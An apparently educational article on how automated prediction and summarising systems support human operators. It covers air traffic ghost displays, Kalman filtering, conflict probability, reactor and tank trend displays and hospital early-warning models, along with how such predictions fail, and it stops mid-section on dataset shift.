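# Automated Predictions and Summaries for Human Operators

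## What it means to automate the analysis of information

Automated information analysis is the use of computers to project, combine or interpret data for a person who still has to decide what to do. Pilots, air traffic controllers, nurses and power-plant crews all use its products, such as a forecast of another aircraft's position in two minutes, a single score for how ill a patient is, or a written summary of the last shift. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the operator is the person who monitors the system and must decide how to respond. The raw data are the readings or records before the computer combines, filters or summarises them.

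An air traffic controller who guides two lines of aircraft towards converging runways has more readings than a person can combine. With six aircraft on each approach, the controller must follow twelve positions, twelve altitudes and twelve speeds, most of which change every few seconds. No single reading shows whether two aircraft will be too close together when they reach the point where the approaches meet. To find out, the controller must judge how far each aircraft still has to fly to that point and compare the two distances, for every pair that might conflict, while talking to the pilots. An anaesthetist does similar mental work with heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. Any one of these can drift for harmless reasons, but a combination of changes can indicate a problem.

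### Four functions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes design standards for the equipment its staff use. One chapter, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. By that definition, a computer that compares the two distances for the controller is automation, even though it moves nothing and gives no orders.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask which jobs a computer should take over, and how fully. They divide an operator's work into four functions. Acquiring information means sensing and registering data, as a radar does. Analysing it means working out what the data imply about the present or the future. Selecting a decision means choosing among possible actions, and implementing it means carrying out that choice. A computer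 can do anywhere from none to all of each function, and one system may automate a great deal of one and very little of another.

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme to build a computer assistant for attack and scout helicopters, had parts that fit all four. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes a module that merged data from several external sources into one picture, which is close to acquisition. Other modules assessed what enemy positions and the helicopter's own condition meant for the mission (analysis), and planners then suggested routes and other courses of action (decision). If the pilots had authorised it beforehand, the system could also send a report of a sighting without the copilot's approval (implementation). A pilot who says that "the automation" was wrong could therefore mean any of four different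 faults.

Parasuraman and his co-authors separated the functions because automation changes the operator's work as well as reducing it, and the changes depend on which function is automated. For decisions, they use a ten-point scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. For analysis, they give a rough order without numbered levels, from prediction through combining variables to summaries.

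### Prediction, integration and summary

Prediction is the lowest level of automated analysis. An algorithm extrapolates incoming data forward in time. For example, a cockpit display can show the projected courses of nearby aircraft, so the pilot doesn't have to imagine where each one is heading. In nuclear power plants, trend displays use a model of the process to show its expected future state beside its present one. Both kinds of display spare the operator a calculation that people do slowly and have trouble holding in memory.

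The next level is integration, in which the computer combines several variables into one value. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate it with the converging runway display aid, which helps controllers manage two lines of approaching aircraft. The aid began with a patent for an invention by Anand Mundra. MITRE's *Display aid for air traffic controllers* (1989) describes the method. The computer measures how far each aircraft on the first approach is from its runway threshold, finds the point at the same distance from the threshold on the second approach, and draws a symbol there, a kind of mirror image that controllers call a ghost. Mundra wanted the ghost to look different from a real aircraft so that controllers would never try to give it an instruction.

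The relevant measure is the stagger, which a 1995 FAA order defines as the difference between two aircraft's distances from the point their approaches share. This equals the distance between one aircraft and the other's ghost. Suppose one aircraft is 8 nautical miles from the common point and another, on the converging approach, is 10.5 miles from it. Without the aid, the controller has to estimate both distances along two lines at an angle, while each distance shrinks by two miles or more per minute. With the aid, the first aircraft's ghost appears 8 miles out on the second approach, and the controller sees a 2.5-mile gap between two symbols on one line, which is the kind of spacing controllers handle all day.

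The aid entered service in US airspace in 1991, though the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) still listed it among small systems at an early stage of pilot testing. Its use has since spread beyond converging runways. The FAA's *JO 7110.663A* (2024) shows ghosts used on merging arrival routes, parallel runways, crossing routes, and departure routes from different airports that join at one point.

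Information managers, as Parasuraman and colleagues call them, are more complex still. These programs give the operator summaries of the data that depend on the context. For this idea they cite Lewis (1998), *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, whose subject was broader. Lewis contrasted two ways of designing software. In one, the user works directly on a model of the task, as when dragging a file into a folder. In the other, the user deals with an agent, an intermediary that responds to requests. He then sorted research on agents using Donald Norman's 1984 model of computer use, which separates the stages of acting on a computer from the stages of evaluating the results. Lewis found that most agents automated a single stage of either acting or evaluating, and he expected more benefit from designs that worked on several stages at once. In these terms, an information manager takes over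 part of the evaluating by sifting and interpreting results before the user sees them.

The helicopter programme had a working example from the same period, the Cockpit Information Manager. It continually estimated what the crew was doing and chose pages and symbols for the cockpit screens to match. While the crew flew towards the target area, the map showed routes and other navigation marks. When an unexpected threat appeared, the software generally removed those marks and drew the threat and the area its weapons could reach. This kind of summary depends on context, because identical sensor readings can produce different screens if the software has inferred a different task.

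A laboratory experiment shows the same data at three degrees of processing. Lewis, Sycara and Payne, in *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, used a simulated ship's radar task in which participants identified targets from readings hidden in menus. For each target they had to settle three matters (whether it was an aircraft, a surface ship or a submarine; civilian or military; peaceful or hostile) and then either clear it or shoot. Each judgement rested on five readings, and opening a new reading wiped the previous one from the screen, so participants had to carry up to five values in their heads. A software agent helped with the first judgement in one of three forms:

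- a list of the readings and their values;
- a table that sorted the values into categories;
- a verdict on the type of target, with a figure for how certain the verdict was.

The list and the table made it easier to monitor the agent, which sometimes made errors. But participants classified targets most accurately when they had the verdict. They were also better at judging whether targets were civilian or military, although the agent did not help with that judgement. One plausible explanation is that the verdict freed memory and time for the rest of the task. The result comes from one simulation, but it counts against the assumption that operators are always better off with data that has been processed less.

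The rungs of the ladder are only loosely ordered. On higher rungs, the computer has done more of the interpreting by the time the operator looks, and it is usually harder to work back from the output to the data. A higher rung doesn't always involve more computation. A trend display that runs a model of a reactor computes far more than the runway aid, which uses geometry to produce its ghost, yet the trend display is on a lower rung.

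### Where analysis stops

Automation at all three levels does not recommend actions to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues separate analysis from recommendation because a recommendation requires assumptions about the costs and values of the possible outcomes, while an analysis can be made without them.

A small calculation makes the point. Suppose a monitor forecasts, with probability *p*, that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously. Let *C* be the harm of treating a patient who did not need it and *L* the harm of leaving a real fall untreated, and assume for simplicity that timely treatment prevents that harm completely. Treating then costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and waiting costs *p* × *L*. Treatment is the better choice when

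*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If an untreated fall is thirty times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, the threshold is about 3%, so treatment is justified at a forecast of 5%. If the drug is three times as risky for another patient, the threshold rises to about 9%, and it is better to wait at the same forecast. The forecast is equally good in both cases. The blood pressure readings don't supply *C* or *L*, so software that recommends treatment must get them from somewhere else. Often a designer has set them in advance without knowing the patient.

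The runway aid's analysis can also serve different aims, which come from the controller and the rules. In poor weather, controllers use the ghost to keep aircraft apart, staggered enough to protect both if each has to abandon its landing. In good weather, according to the FAA's 1995 order, they can use it for nearly the opposite aim, "tieing", which means bringing two aircraft to their separate runways at or near the same moment.

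In practice the boundary can blur. The FAA's *Dependent Converging Instrument Approaches (DCIA) with Converging Runway Display Aid (CRDA)* (2017) allows a ghost to be offset from the position of the aircraft that produces it, depending on the operation. If the offset equals the required spacing, the controller only has to place the next aircraft on the ghost, and the display then includes a judgement about acceptable risk, because the spacing is itself such a judgement. The FAA's procedure for these approaches has required at least 2 nautical miles between any pair, because controllers generally do not know the final approach speeds. For a fast aircraft ahead of a slow one, half a mile might give the same protection.

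Lewis and colleagues say that the agent that gave a verdict in the radar experiment performed the full decision task, because naming the type of target was one of the participants' decisions. Under the four-function model, the same verdict counts as analysis, because it states what the target is and a person still chooses whether to shoot. The model's usage is more helpful here, partly because experiments have found that unreliable recommendations do more harm than unreliable information about the state of the system. Some cases are still hard to classify, including alarms, because their designers must choose the level of danger at which they sound.

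### Highlighting and filtering

Parasuraman and colleagues also separate two ways of directing an operator's attention. Highlighting makes some items stand out but keeps the others on the screen, as when an air traffic controller's display brightens the label of an aircraft that may be in conflict. Filtering shows only the selected items. They classify both as information acquisition, but the distinction also applies to analysis, because a forecast, score or summary can appear either beside the raw data or in place of them.

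Highlighting and filtering differ most when the software selects the wrong aircraft. If the software brightens the wrong label, the aircraft that deserved attention is still visible, and a controller who scans the whole screen may find it, although the bright label draws the eye away from dim ones. If a filter removes that aircraft, the screen still looks complete, so the controller needs some outside reason to suspect that something is missing and then has to look for it elsewhere.

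The runway aid is safer in this respect because it adds ghosts and keeps the real aircraft on the screen. The Cockpit Information Manager was riskier because it removed lower-priority symbols when they overloaded the screen or the crew. Its designers had a reason for this, since a cluttered map can hide a threat as effectively as a filter can. They also gave each pilot four small buttons that displayed the tasks the software had inferred for the crew and for itself, and a pilot could press a button to correct the inference. Miller reports that earlier systems of this type had no such direct way to see and change the inference. The buttons let pilots notice when the software had inferred the wrong task, but did not list the symbols it had removed.

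### Terms for the operator's response

In the four-function model, the main criterion for evaluating a design is its effect on the operator's performance. Secondary criteria include how often the automation is right and how serious the consequences of its errors are. Research on operator performance relies on a few terms that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

*Reliability* is the share of the automation's outputs that are correct. *Trust* is the operator's attitude towards the automation. *Dependence* is how far the operator's behaviour follows the automation, regardless of how much trust the operator reports. *Complacency* is checking the raw data less often than the automation's reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is following an automated output instead of weighing the available evidence. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what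 is likely to happen next.

An operator's trust in an aid can differ from their dependence on it. A controller who thinks little of the runway aid may still follow its ghosts on a busy evening because there is no time to estimate the spacing any other way, and one who thinks highly of it may check every gap out of habit. The second controller would score higher for trust on a questionnaire, but a record of their actions would show that the first depends more on the aid. Complacency and automation bias are also distinct, although both can lead to the same accident. A complacent controller does not look at the real aircraft that the ghost represents, while one with automation bias may look, see that something is wrong, and follow the ghost anyway.

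Complacency is the hardest of the six to establish, because its definition includes a standard for how much checking is enough. Rarely checking an aid may be a sensible use of attention if the aid is almost never wrong, but would be negligent if the aid is poor. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how reliable the automation was and have some account of how much checking that reliability deserved.

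## How algorithms predict from incoming data

A forecast on an operator's screen comes from several calculations in a row. Software reduces the noise in sensor measurements, estimates the present state of the aircraft, patient or plant, and projects that state forward. The last step is to work out how wrong the projection could be, but many systems skip it.

Projecting a position forward magnifies the noise in the data. Suppose a radar reports an aircraft's position every 12 seconds with a typical error of 0.1 nautical miles. If the software calculates speed from the last two reports, the speed will typically be off by about 40 knots, and that error alone shifts the predicted position by 3.5 miles five minutes ahead. Averaging reduces the noise but introduces a delay. The mean of the last five reports has less than half the error of a single report, but it gives the aircraft's position 24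 seconds ago, and a jet at 480 knots covers 3.2 miles in that time. Prediction software therefore combines its readings with a model of how the aircraft moves, so that the smoothed estimate doesn't lag behind.

### Straight-line projection

The simplest model assumes that each aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. The software subtracts one aircraft's position and velocity from the other's. This leaves a relative position *x* and a relative velocity *v*, as though one aircraft were standing still while the other moved past it. The time until they are closest is

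*t* = −(*x* · *v*) / |*v*|²

where *x* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching components and |*v*| is the relative speed. The distance between them at that moment is the length of *x* + *vt*.

For example, suppose two aircraft at the same altitude have a relative position of (40, 4) nautical miles and a relative velocity of (−8, 0) miles per minute. Then *x* · *v* is −320 and |*v*|² is 64, so they are closest after 5 minutes. By then the 40-mile component has shrunk to zero, and they pass 4 miles apart.

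Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, apply the same geometry to drones. They define a conflict as a predicted loss of separation that begins within the look-ahead time, which is how far ahead the algorithm predicts. Crewed aircraft usually need about 5 miles of separation, so the pair above is in conflict because the gap is predicted to drop below 5 miles in a little over four and a half minutes.

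The method needs only positions and velocities, so it works for aircraft whose plans are unknown, such as a drone on a surveillance flight. But it misses conflicts that a planned turn will create. Rahman and his co-authors suggest running the test on the intended velocity as well, before the aircraft turns.

### The Kalman filter

A straight-line projection is only as accurate as the position and velocity that go into it. A common way to estimate them is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman developed in the late 1950s. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues note in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) that an extended version ran on the Apollo spacecraft's small navigation computer. The filter stores an estimate of the state, such as position and speed, and a measure of its uncertainty. It doesn't need to keep earlier measurements, because each new estimate depends only on the previous one and the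 latest measurement.

Each cycle has two steps. The filter first predicts. For an aircraft at steady speed, the new position is the old position plus speed multiplied by time, and the speed stays the same. The filter then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

corrected estimate = predicted estimate + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

In symbols, with a prime for predicted values,

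*x̂* = *x̂*′ + *K*(*z* − *Hx̂*′)

Here *z* is the measurement, and *H* converts a state into the reading the sensor should give for it. The difference in brackets is called the innovation. The gain *K* sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to its estimate. When a sensor measures a single quantity directly, the gain is

*K* = *P*′ / (*P*′ + *R*)

where *P*′ is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prediction's error and *R* is the variance of the sensor's error. A precise sensor gives a gain close to 1, and the estimate follows the readings. A noisy sensor gives a gain close to 0, and the estimate stays near the prediction.

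Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 50.0 miles from the radar, with a standard deviation of 0.3 miles, and the radar reports 50.4 miles with a standard deviation of 0.4. The gain is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36. The corrected estimate is 50.0 + 0.36 × 0.4, about 50.14 miles. Its variance is (1 − *K*) × *P*′, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 miles, smaller than the prediction's or the radar's.

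When the filter tracks several quantities, the gain becomes a matrix, and the filter can correct values that no sensor measures. In *Recursive KalmanNet*, Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) test their methods on an object that moves at nearly constant speed and has only its position measured. If such an object is repeatedly measured ahead of its predicted position, its speed is probably higher than estimated, so the filter raises both the position and speed estimates. So even when a radar reports only positions, the filter can estimate the velocity needed for a straight-line projection.

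To forecast, the software repeats the prediction step without any corrections. Uncertainty then grows in two ways. Each step adds some variance for disturbances the model leaves out, such as gusts, and any error in the speed keeps adding to the error in position. If the errors in position and speed are independent, with standard deviations *a* and *b*, and the disturbances are small enough to ignore, the standard deviation of the position after time *t* is

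√(*a*² + (*bt*)²)

In short-range predictions, most of the error comes from *a*, the uncertainty about where the aircraft is now. Further ahead, *bt* contributes most of the error, which grows almost in proportion to time.

The Kalman filter gives the best possible estimate when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), independent from one reading to the next, and of known size. Real sensors often don't meet these conditions. Mortada and colleagues, who work at a navigation company, give the example of satellite positioning, where errors persist as long as the atmospheric conditions that cause them and differ between cities and open country. Engineers often cope by giving the filter a larger *R*, which makes it more robust to bad readings but slower to respond to good ones.

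Recent work uses neural networks to choose the gain. A method called KalmanNet keeps the filter's two steps but uses a network trained on examples to calculate the gain from recent measurements and innovations, so nobody has to specify the size of the noise. The original version produced no measure of uncertainty, so an operator would have seen a position with no indication of how much to rely on it. Mortada and colleagues added a second network to estimate the uncertainty.

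The learned filter was tested on simulated data with irregular measurement noise, against an ordinary Kalman filter that assumed one average noise level. The two were about equally accurate at the lowest of five noise settings, and the learned filter's mean squared error was roughly a fifth lower at the other four. An earlier learned filter did worse at estimating its own uncertainty. In one setting, its squared errors were about 13 times as large as its uncertainty estimate implied, whereas the ordinary filter's estimate was right in all five. The learned gain therefore improved accuracy modestly, and a badly learned uncertainty estimate would have harmed an operator more than that improvement helped.

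*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) notes that a learned filter remains specialised to the conditions in its training examples, and proposes a way to detect when conditions have changed. For targets that manoeuvre, *IMMNet* (2026) combines KalmanNet with an older technique that runs several motion models side by side, for example one for straight flight and one for turns.

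### Three ways to project an aircraft's path

A good estimate of the present still leaves open what the aircraft will do next. Kuchar and Yang (1997), in *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*, sorted 33 models and systems by how they answered that question:

- A nominal projection follows a single path, such as a straight line or a steady turn, and does not account for uncertainty.
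- A worst-case projection assumes that the aircraft does something extreme, such as turning directly towards other traffic.
- A probabilistic projection considers many possible paths, each weighted by how likely it is.

Kuchar and Yang classified 18 of the 33 as nominal, nine as probabilistic and six as worst-case. All three systems already in operational use were nominal, including the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots less than a minute before a possible collision. An airliner has little time to depart from its projected path in that period, so a single path is a reasonable approximation. Kuchar and Yang thought that ignoring uncertainty was a bigger problem for predictions further ahead.

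Worst-case projection has the opposite weakness. An aircraft at 480 knots that turns 10 degrees off its course will be about 7 miles from its predicted position after 5 minutes and 28 miles from it after 20. If controllers had to protect all the airspace each aircraft could reach by turning, very few aircraft could use that airspace. Kuchar and Yang thought the approach might still suit aircraft that must stay inside a fixed corridor, because the corridor limits how far they can stray.

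They considered probabilistic projection a reasonable balance because it lets a designer weigh safety directly against unnecessary alerts. It requires more information than the other two methods because someone has to specify how likely each departure from the expected path is. Its predictions are only as reliable as those probabilities, which may have been estimated in different traffic or weather.

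*Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts* (Karr and Vivona, 2006) describes a method for a NASA prototype that helps pilots maintain their own safe distance from other aircraft. The software surrounds each predicted path with a tube in which the aircraft is very likely to stay. It reports a conflict if two aircraft could come too close while each remains inside its tube. The method considers the worst case for ordinary prediction errors, but it does not account for new manoeuvres by the pilot.

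The tube changes shape with the phase of flight. It is thin in level flight, then extends downwards just before the point where the aircraft should begin its descent, because pilots often start down a little early. The upper edge stays close to the path there, since raising it would produce false conflicts with aircraft cruising above. A tube of constant size would have to be large enough for the descent along the whole route, so it would produce more false alarms in level flight.

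### How uncertainty grows with look-ahead time

The error in an aircraft's predicted position is mostly along its direction of flight. Pilots and autopilots steer back towards the planned track, so the sideways error stays roughly constant, often under half a mile with a modern flight computer. In cruise, however, crews usually hold a constant airspeed and let the wind change their speed over the ground. If the wind forecast is wrong by 15 knots, the error along the track grows by a quarter of a mile every minute.

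In *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, Paielli and Erzberger (1996) use such errors to estimate the probability of conflict between two aircraft. They model each aircraft's errors as normally distributed and combine them into a single error for the pair. They can then calculate the probability using only the predicted gap between the aircraft and the spread of the combined error.

The pair of aircraft above can serve as an illustration. An error along the line of their relative motion changes when they pass each other, but only a sideways error changes how far apart they are when they do. Let the standard deviation of the sideways gap be √(0.2² + (0.3*t*)²) miles, with *t* in minutes. This is the Kalman filter's formula with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The value of *b* is realistic: two jets at 480 knots on courses 60 degrees apart have a relative speed of 8 miles per minute,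 and if each drifts from its prediction by a quarter of a mile per minute, independently of the other, the sideways gap drifts by about 0.3. (Aircraft close together fly in similar winds, so in practice some of the error cancels.)

After 5 minutes the standard deviation is about 1.5 miles. The aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other if the true sideways gap is between −5 and +5 miles, where a negative value means they pass on the other side. With a predicted gap of 4 miles, the upper limit is 1 mile away, or 0.66 standard deviations, and the lower limit is too far away to affect the result much. The normal distribution gives a probability of about 75% that they will pass within 5 miles.

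If the software predicts the same 4-mile gap 20 minutes ahead, the standard deviation is 6 miles and the probability falls to about 50%. The table also includes two other look-ahead times and a pair of aircraft with a predicted gap of 6 miles, for which a nominal projection would show no conflict.

| Look-ahead time | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of passing within 5 miles, predicted gap 4 miles | Chance of passing within 5 miles, predicted gap 6 miles |
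|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.4 miles | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 miles | 75% | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 miles | 63% | 37% |
| 20 minutes | 6.0 miles | 50% | 40% |

If two aircraft are predicted to pass each other in one minute, a predicted separation of 4 miles rather than 6 determines whether they will come within 5 miles of each other. Twenty minutes ahead, the same difference hardly changes the odds, although a nominal display would still show the 4-mile pair in conflict and the 6-mile pair clear. At that range, even a predicted collision would have only about a 60% chance of bringing the aircraft within 5 miles.

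Timing errors matter in the same way when a hazard is temporary. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) tests a flight path designed to cross areas of dangerous weather while each is inactive. The nominal check found no conflict. The software then used a Kalman filter's estimate of speed uncertainty to calculate how late the aircraft might be. One arrival, predicted about 600 seconds into the flight, could be 139 seconds late, which would put the aircraft in the area while the hazard was active. The case was built to show this effect, so it does not indicate how often real flights would be affected.

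Uncertainty also makes conflicts harder to detect at the edge of the look-ahead time. Rahman and colleagues found that when a loss of separation was due to begin exactly at that limit, the chance of detecting it was below 50%. This is expected because about half of the noisy estimates place it just beyond the limit, and some of the rest miss the conflict altogether. But the software repeats the calculation as the aircraft approach, so it has further chances to detect the conflict. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for drones than for airliners because drones typically need only 50 to 200 metres of separation, and a given error in position is a much larger share of that distance.

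### Trend displays in process control

Operators in a power station or chemical plant want to know where a level, temperature or pressure is heading. *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Wickens, 1991) describes such plants as sets of interacting variables that follow partly predictable rules. These rules relate a variable to its own past or to other variables. A straight line through recent readings uses only the variable's own past, while a model-based trend display also uses the relations between variables, usually as equations for how mass and heat move through the plant.

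For example, water flows into a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres at 1 cubic metre per minute. It drains out at 0.25 cubic metres per minute for each metre of depth, so the depth is steady at 4 metres. Then a fault halves the inflow. At that moment, a line through the past readings is flat and doesn't predict the fall. Once the readings show the depth falling by 5 centimetres a minute, a straight line predicts that the tank will be empty in about 80 minutes. This is also wrong, because the outflow slows as the depth falls, and the depth settles at 2 metres.

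A model-based display calculates the change in depth per minute as

(inflow − 0.25 × depth) / 10

and applies this repeatedly. As the tank empties, the outflow weakens, so the fall slows down. The predicted depth is about 3.6 metres after 10 minutes, 2.7 after 40 and 2.3 after 80, and it eventually settles at 2 metres. The model can produce this curve as soon as the flow meter registers the change, before the depth has visibly moved. The operator sees the predicted curve as a continuation of the recorded one and can tell whether the level will cross a limit and roughly when.

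The same equation can serve as the prediction step of a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate with each new depth reading. A persistent innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted depth, may mean that the equation leaves something out. If the readings stay lower than predicted, for example, the tank may have a leak.

### Learned risk models

A learned risk model uses a ward patient's recent readings, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, to estimate the probability that a particular event will happen within a set time. It learns from hospitals' large archives of past patients which combinations of readings tended to come before such events. The model relies on past cases because no equation reliably predicts a patient's readings a day ahead.

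eCARTv5, an early warning model for hospital wards, shows what the designers have to decide. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois between 2006 and 2022. It uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, notes by nurses and recent trends. The most influential was the patient's highest breathing rate in the previous 24 hours.

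Hospital data have gaps, which the software generally filled by carrying the last recorded value forward. For blood gases and lactate it did so for only 24 hours, because these values change quickly and doctors tend to order the tests only when a patient is already getting worse.

The outcome label is the event a model learns to predict, and it can differ between models that are all said to predict "deterioration". For eCARTv5 it was death on the ward or a direct transfer from the ward to intensive care. Transfers depend partly on staff decisions, so the model learns something about when doctors moved patients as well as how ill the patients were. Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones. Other designers use labels that depend less on such decisions. *MultiCardioNet* describes an earlier model by Thiele and colleagues that predicted, 10 hours ahead,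 whether a patient would reach 2 points on a short bedside score for severe infection. Two of the model's four inputs, breathing rate and blood pressure, also contribute to that score, so the model was largely forecasting future values of its own inputs.

The prediction window is the period within which the event must occur. A longer window gives staff more time but less information about when to act. During training, the eCARTv5 team divided each stay into 8-hour blocks and used the data at the start of a block to predict an event within it. Nurses record the sickest patients' vital signs most often, and the fixed blocks kept those patients from having too much weight in the data. To test the model, the team used a 24-hour window and calculated a new score whenever a new observation arrived.

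The team used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. Only about one admission in thirty included a transfer to intensive care, and such methods can learn poorly from rare events. The team therefore discarded enough uneventful cases to make half of the training examples positive. A model trained on this mixture overstates the risk unless its output is adjusted. The team transformed the output and then scaled it to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage risk. In the test on past records, death or transfer followed within 24 hours for only 14% of observations that scored 97 or more.

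### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers judge a risk model on two properties. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases. They usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event receives a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

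On 1.77 million past admissions to 21 other hospitals, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834. An older version, eCARTv2, reached 0.775, and the National Early Warning Score, a simpler tool that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, reached 0.766. Churpek and colleagues write that the new version was ahead in every hospital, but in their table the older one scored slightly higher, at 0.812 against 0.807, in the health system that supplied more than half of these admissions. One affiliation on the paper is AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for the product, so an independent comparison would be useful.

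The team also ran the model on live data from about 206,000 new admissions, where its AUROC was 0.828. For part of this group, they later recalculated the scores from stored records, which gave an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.817 from the live data. One possible reason is that staff correct entries and backdate vital signs, so stored records can contain information that was not available at the bedside at the time. The difference was small here, but testing only on stored records would not have revealed it.

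Testing at new hospitals is still uncommon. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 572 studies of models for intensive care and found that only 14.7% included it, although the share rose to 23.9% by 2023. When researchers did test a model at a new hospital, its AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, about half of eCARTv5's lead over the National Early Warning Score.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 5 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 5% should have the event, and about three-quarters of aircraft pairs with a stated 75% chance of passing within 5 miles of each other should do so. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a fault halved every probability, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 5% would appear to have a risk of 2.5%. If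 treatment is justified above 3%, that patient would not receive it. In the live test, eCARTv5 was well calibrated at lower scores but underestimated the risk at higher scores, among the patients who most needed attention.

Some studies report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, but the score depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs. If 2% of patients have the event, a model that gives everyone a 2% risk scores 0.0196 even though it does not distinguish between patients.

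This makes some results look better than they are. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from the original source and 0.78 on patients from elsewhere. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.0190 to 0.0158, probably because the event was rarer in the second group. The calibration curves were more informative, showing that the random forest overestimated the higher risks, while a simpler statistical model tended to underestimate risk.

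Many studies do not report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 33 systematic reviews of prognostic and early warning models, found that discrimination was the main measure and calibration was rarely addressed. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, which includes studies up to 2026, lists 13 models that predict kidney injury and marks calibration as not reported for 11. Of the two with results, one was well calibrated at every site and the other overestimated the risk.

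## How predictions fail

A prediction can go wrong because of the readings, the model's assumptions, the cases the model learned from, or what people do after seeing it. Most of these faults don't show on the display, where a predicted position or risk score usually looks the same whether or not it is sound, so the operator has to find them by other means. The software sometimes holds evidence of a fault, such as a Kalman filter's innovations (the differences between actual and predicted measurements), but the operator sees it only if a designer has put it on the screen.

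### Noisy and missing readings

Noise is the easiest fault to see. If radar reports scatter, the predicted positions jump from one update to the next, and a controller who sees this can discount them. Filtering removes most of the jitter, so a controller can't tell from a smooth track alone whether the radar is good or its poor data has been heavily smoothed.

A stuck sensor produces no jitter. Suppose the depth sensor jams at 4 metres in the tank from the previous section, where the depth falls from 4 metres towards 2 after a fault halves the inflow. A straight line through the readings is flat and predicts 4 metres indefinitely. A display that uses the tank's equation predicts a fall, but the readings stay at 4 metres at every update. This disagreement gives the operator a reason to go and look at the tank, though it doesn't show whether the sensor or the equation is wrong.

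In hospitals, the more common problem is that nobody has taken a recent reading. If a nurse records a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute at 8 a.m. and the rate rises to 28 by noon, a model that carries old values forward still uses 16 until someone measures again. The score looks current unless staff can see how old each input is.

Sometimes a model is missing an input and has no earlier value to use instead. Epic Systems, a US records company, sells a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In the first hour of a visit, the current version gives erratic scores for patients whose complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, has not come back. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, discarded those scores, as Epic recommends. At the four health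 systems they studied, the analysis left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score. Leaving the score blank on the screen would show operators that no usable score exists yet, which they cannot tell from an erratic score because it looks like any other.

### Assumptions that stop holding

A straight-line projection becomes wrong as soon as the aircraft turns. If a jet at 480 knots turns at one degree per second for 30 seconds and then flies straight, two minutes after the turn began it is about 7 miles from the position projected before the turn, which is more than the usual separation. At first the controller sees nothing unusual, because the projected line is as sharp as before and swings round only as new radar reports arrive. It swings more slowly if the software smooths the reports heavily. The controller knows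 to disregard the line after ordering a turn, but has no such warning when a pilot turns unprompted to avoid a storm.

Showing the uncertainty does little to help with this fault. Paielli and Erzberger's conflict probabilities account for wind and measurement errors around each aircraft's expected path, but not for the chance that a pilot abandons that path. A display could therefore show a 1% chance of conflict, which would be correct if both aircraft kept to their plans, while one of them is turning towards the other. The designer can widen the margins to cover turns, but this brings the extra alerts that come with worst-case projection.

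Process models can fail in a way that the operator eventually notices. Suppose the tank also springs a leak of 0.1 cubic metres a minute at the moment the inflow halves. The depth now falls towards 1.6 metres, but the equation has no term for a leak, so every new forecast still ends at 2 metres. This looks reasonable for about 72 minutes, while the real depth is still above 2 metres and falling. After that, the forecasts show the depth rising back to 2 metres while the recorded depth keeps dropping.

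A display that kept old forecasts on the screen would expose the leak much sooner. After 20 minutes, the level is already 16 centimetres below the curve the software drew at the start, but most of that evidence disappears if each new forecast replaces the last.

### Cases unlike the training data

Researchers call it dataset shift when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of sepsis prediction, lists patients, staff practices and data quality as sources of such differences between hospitals.

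A change in the patients can spoil the probabilities even if the illness looks the same everywhere. Suppose a model learned from hospitals where 7% of patients develop sepsis and then moves to one where 2% do. It may rank patients as well as before, but the odds for each patient should shrink by the factor

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.27

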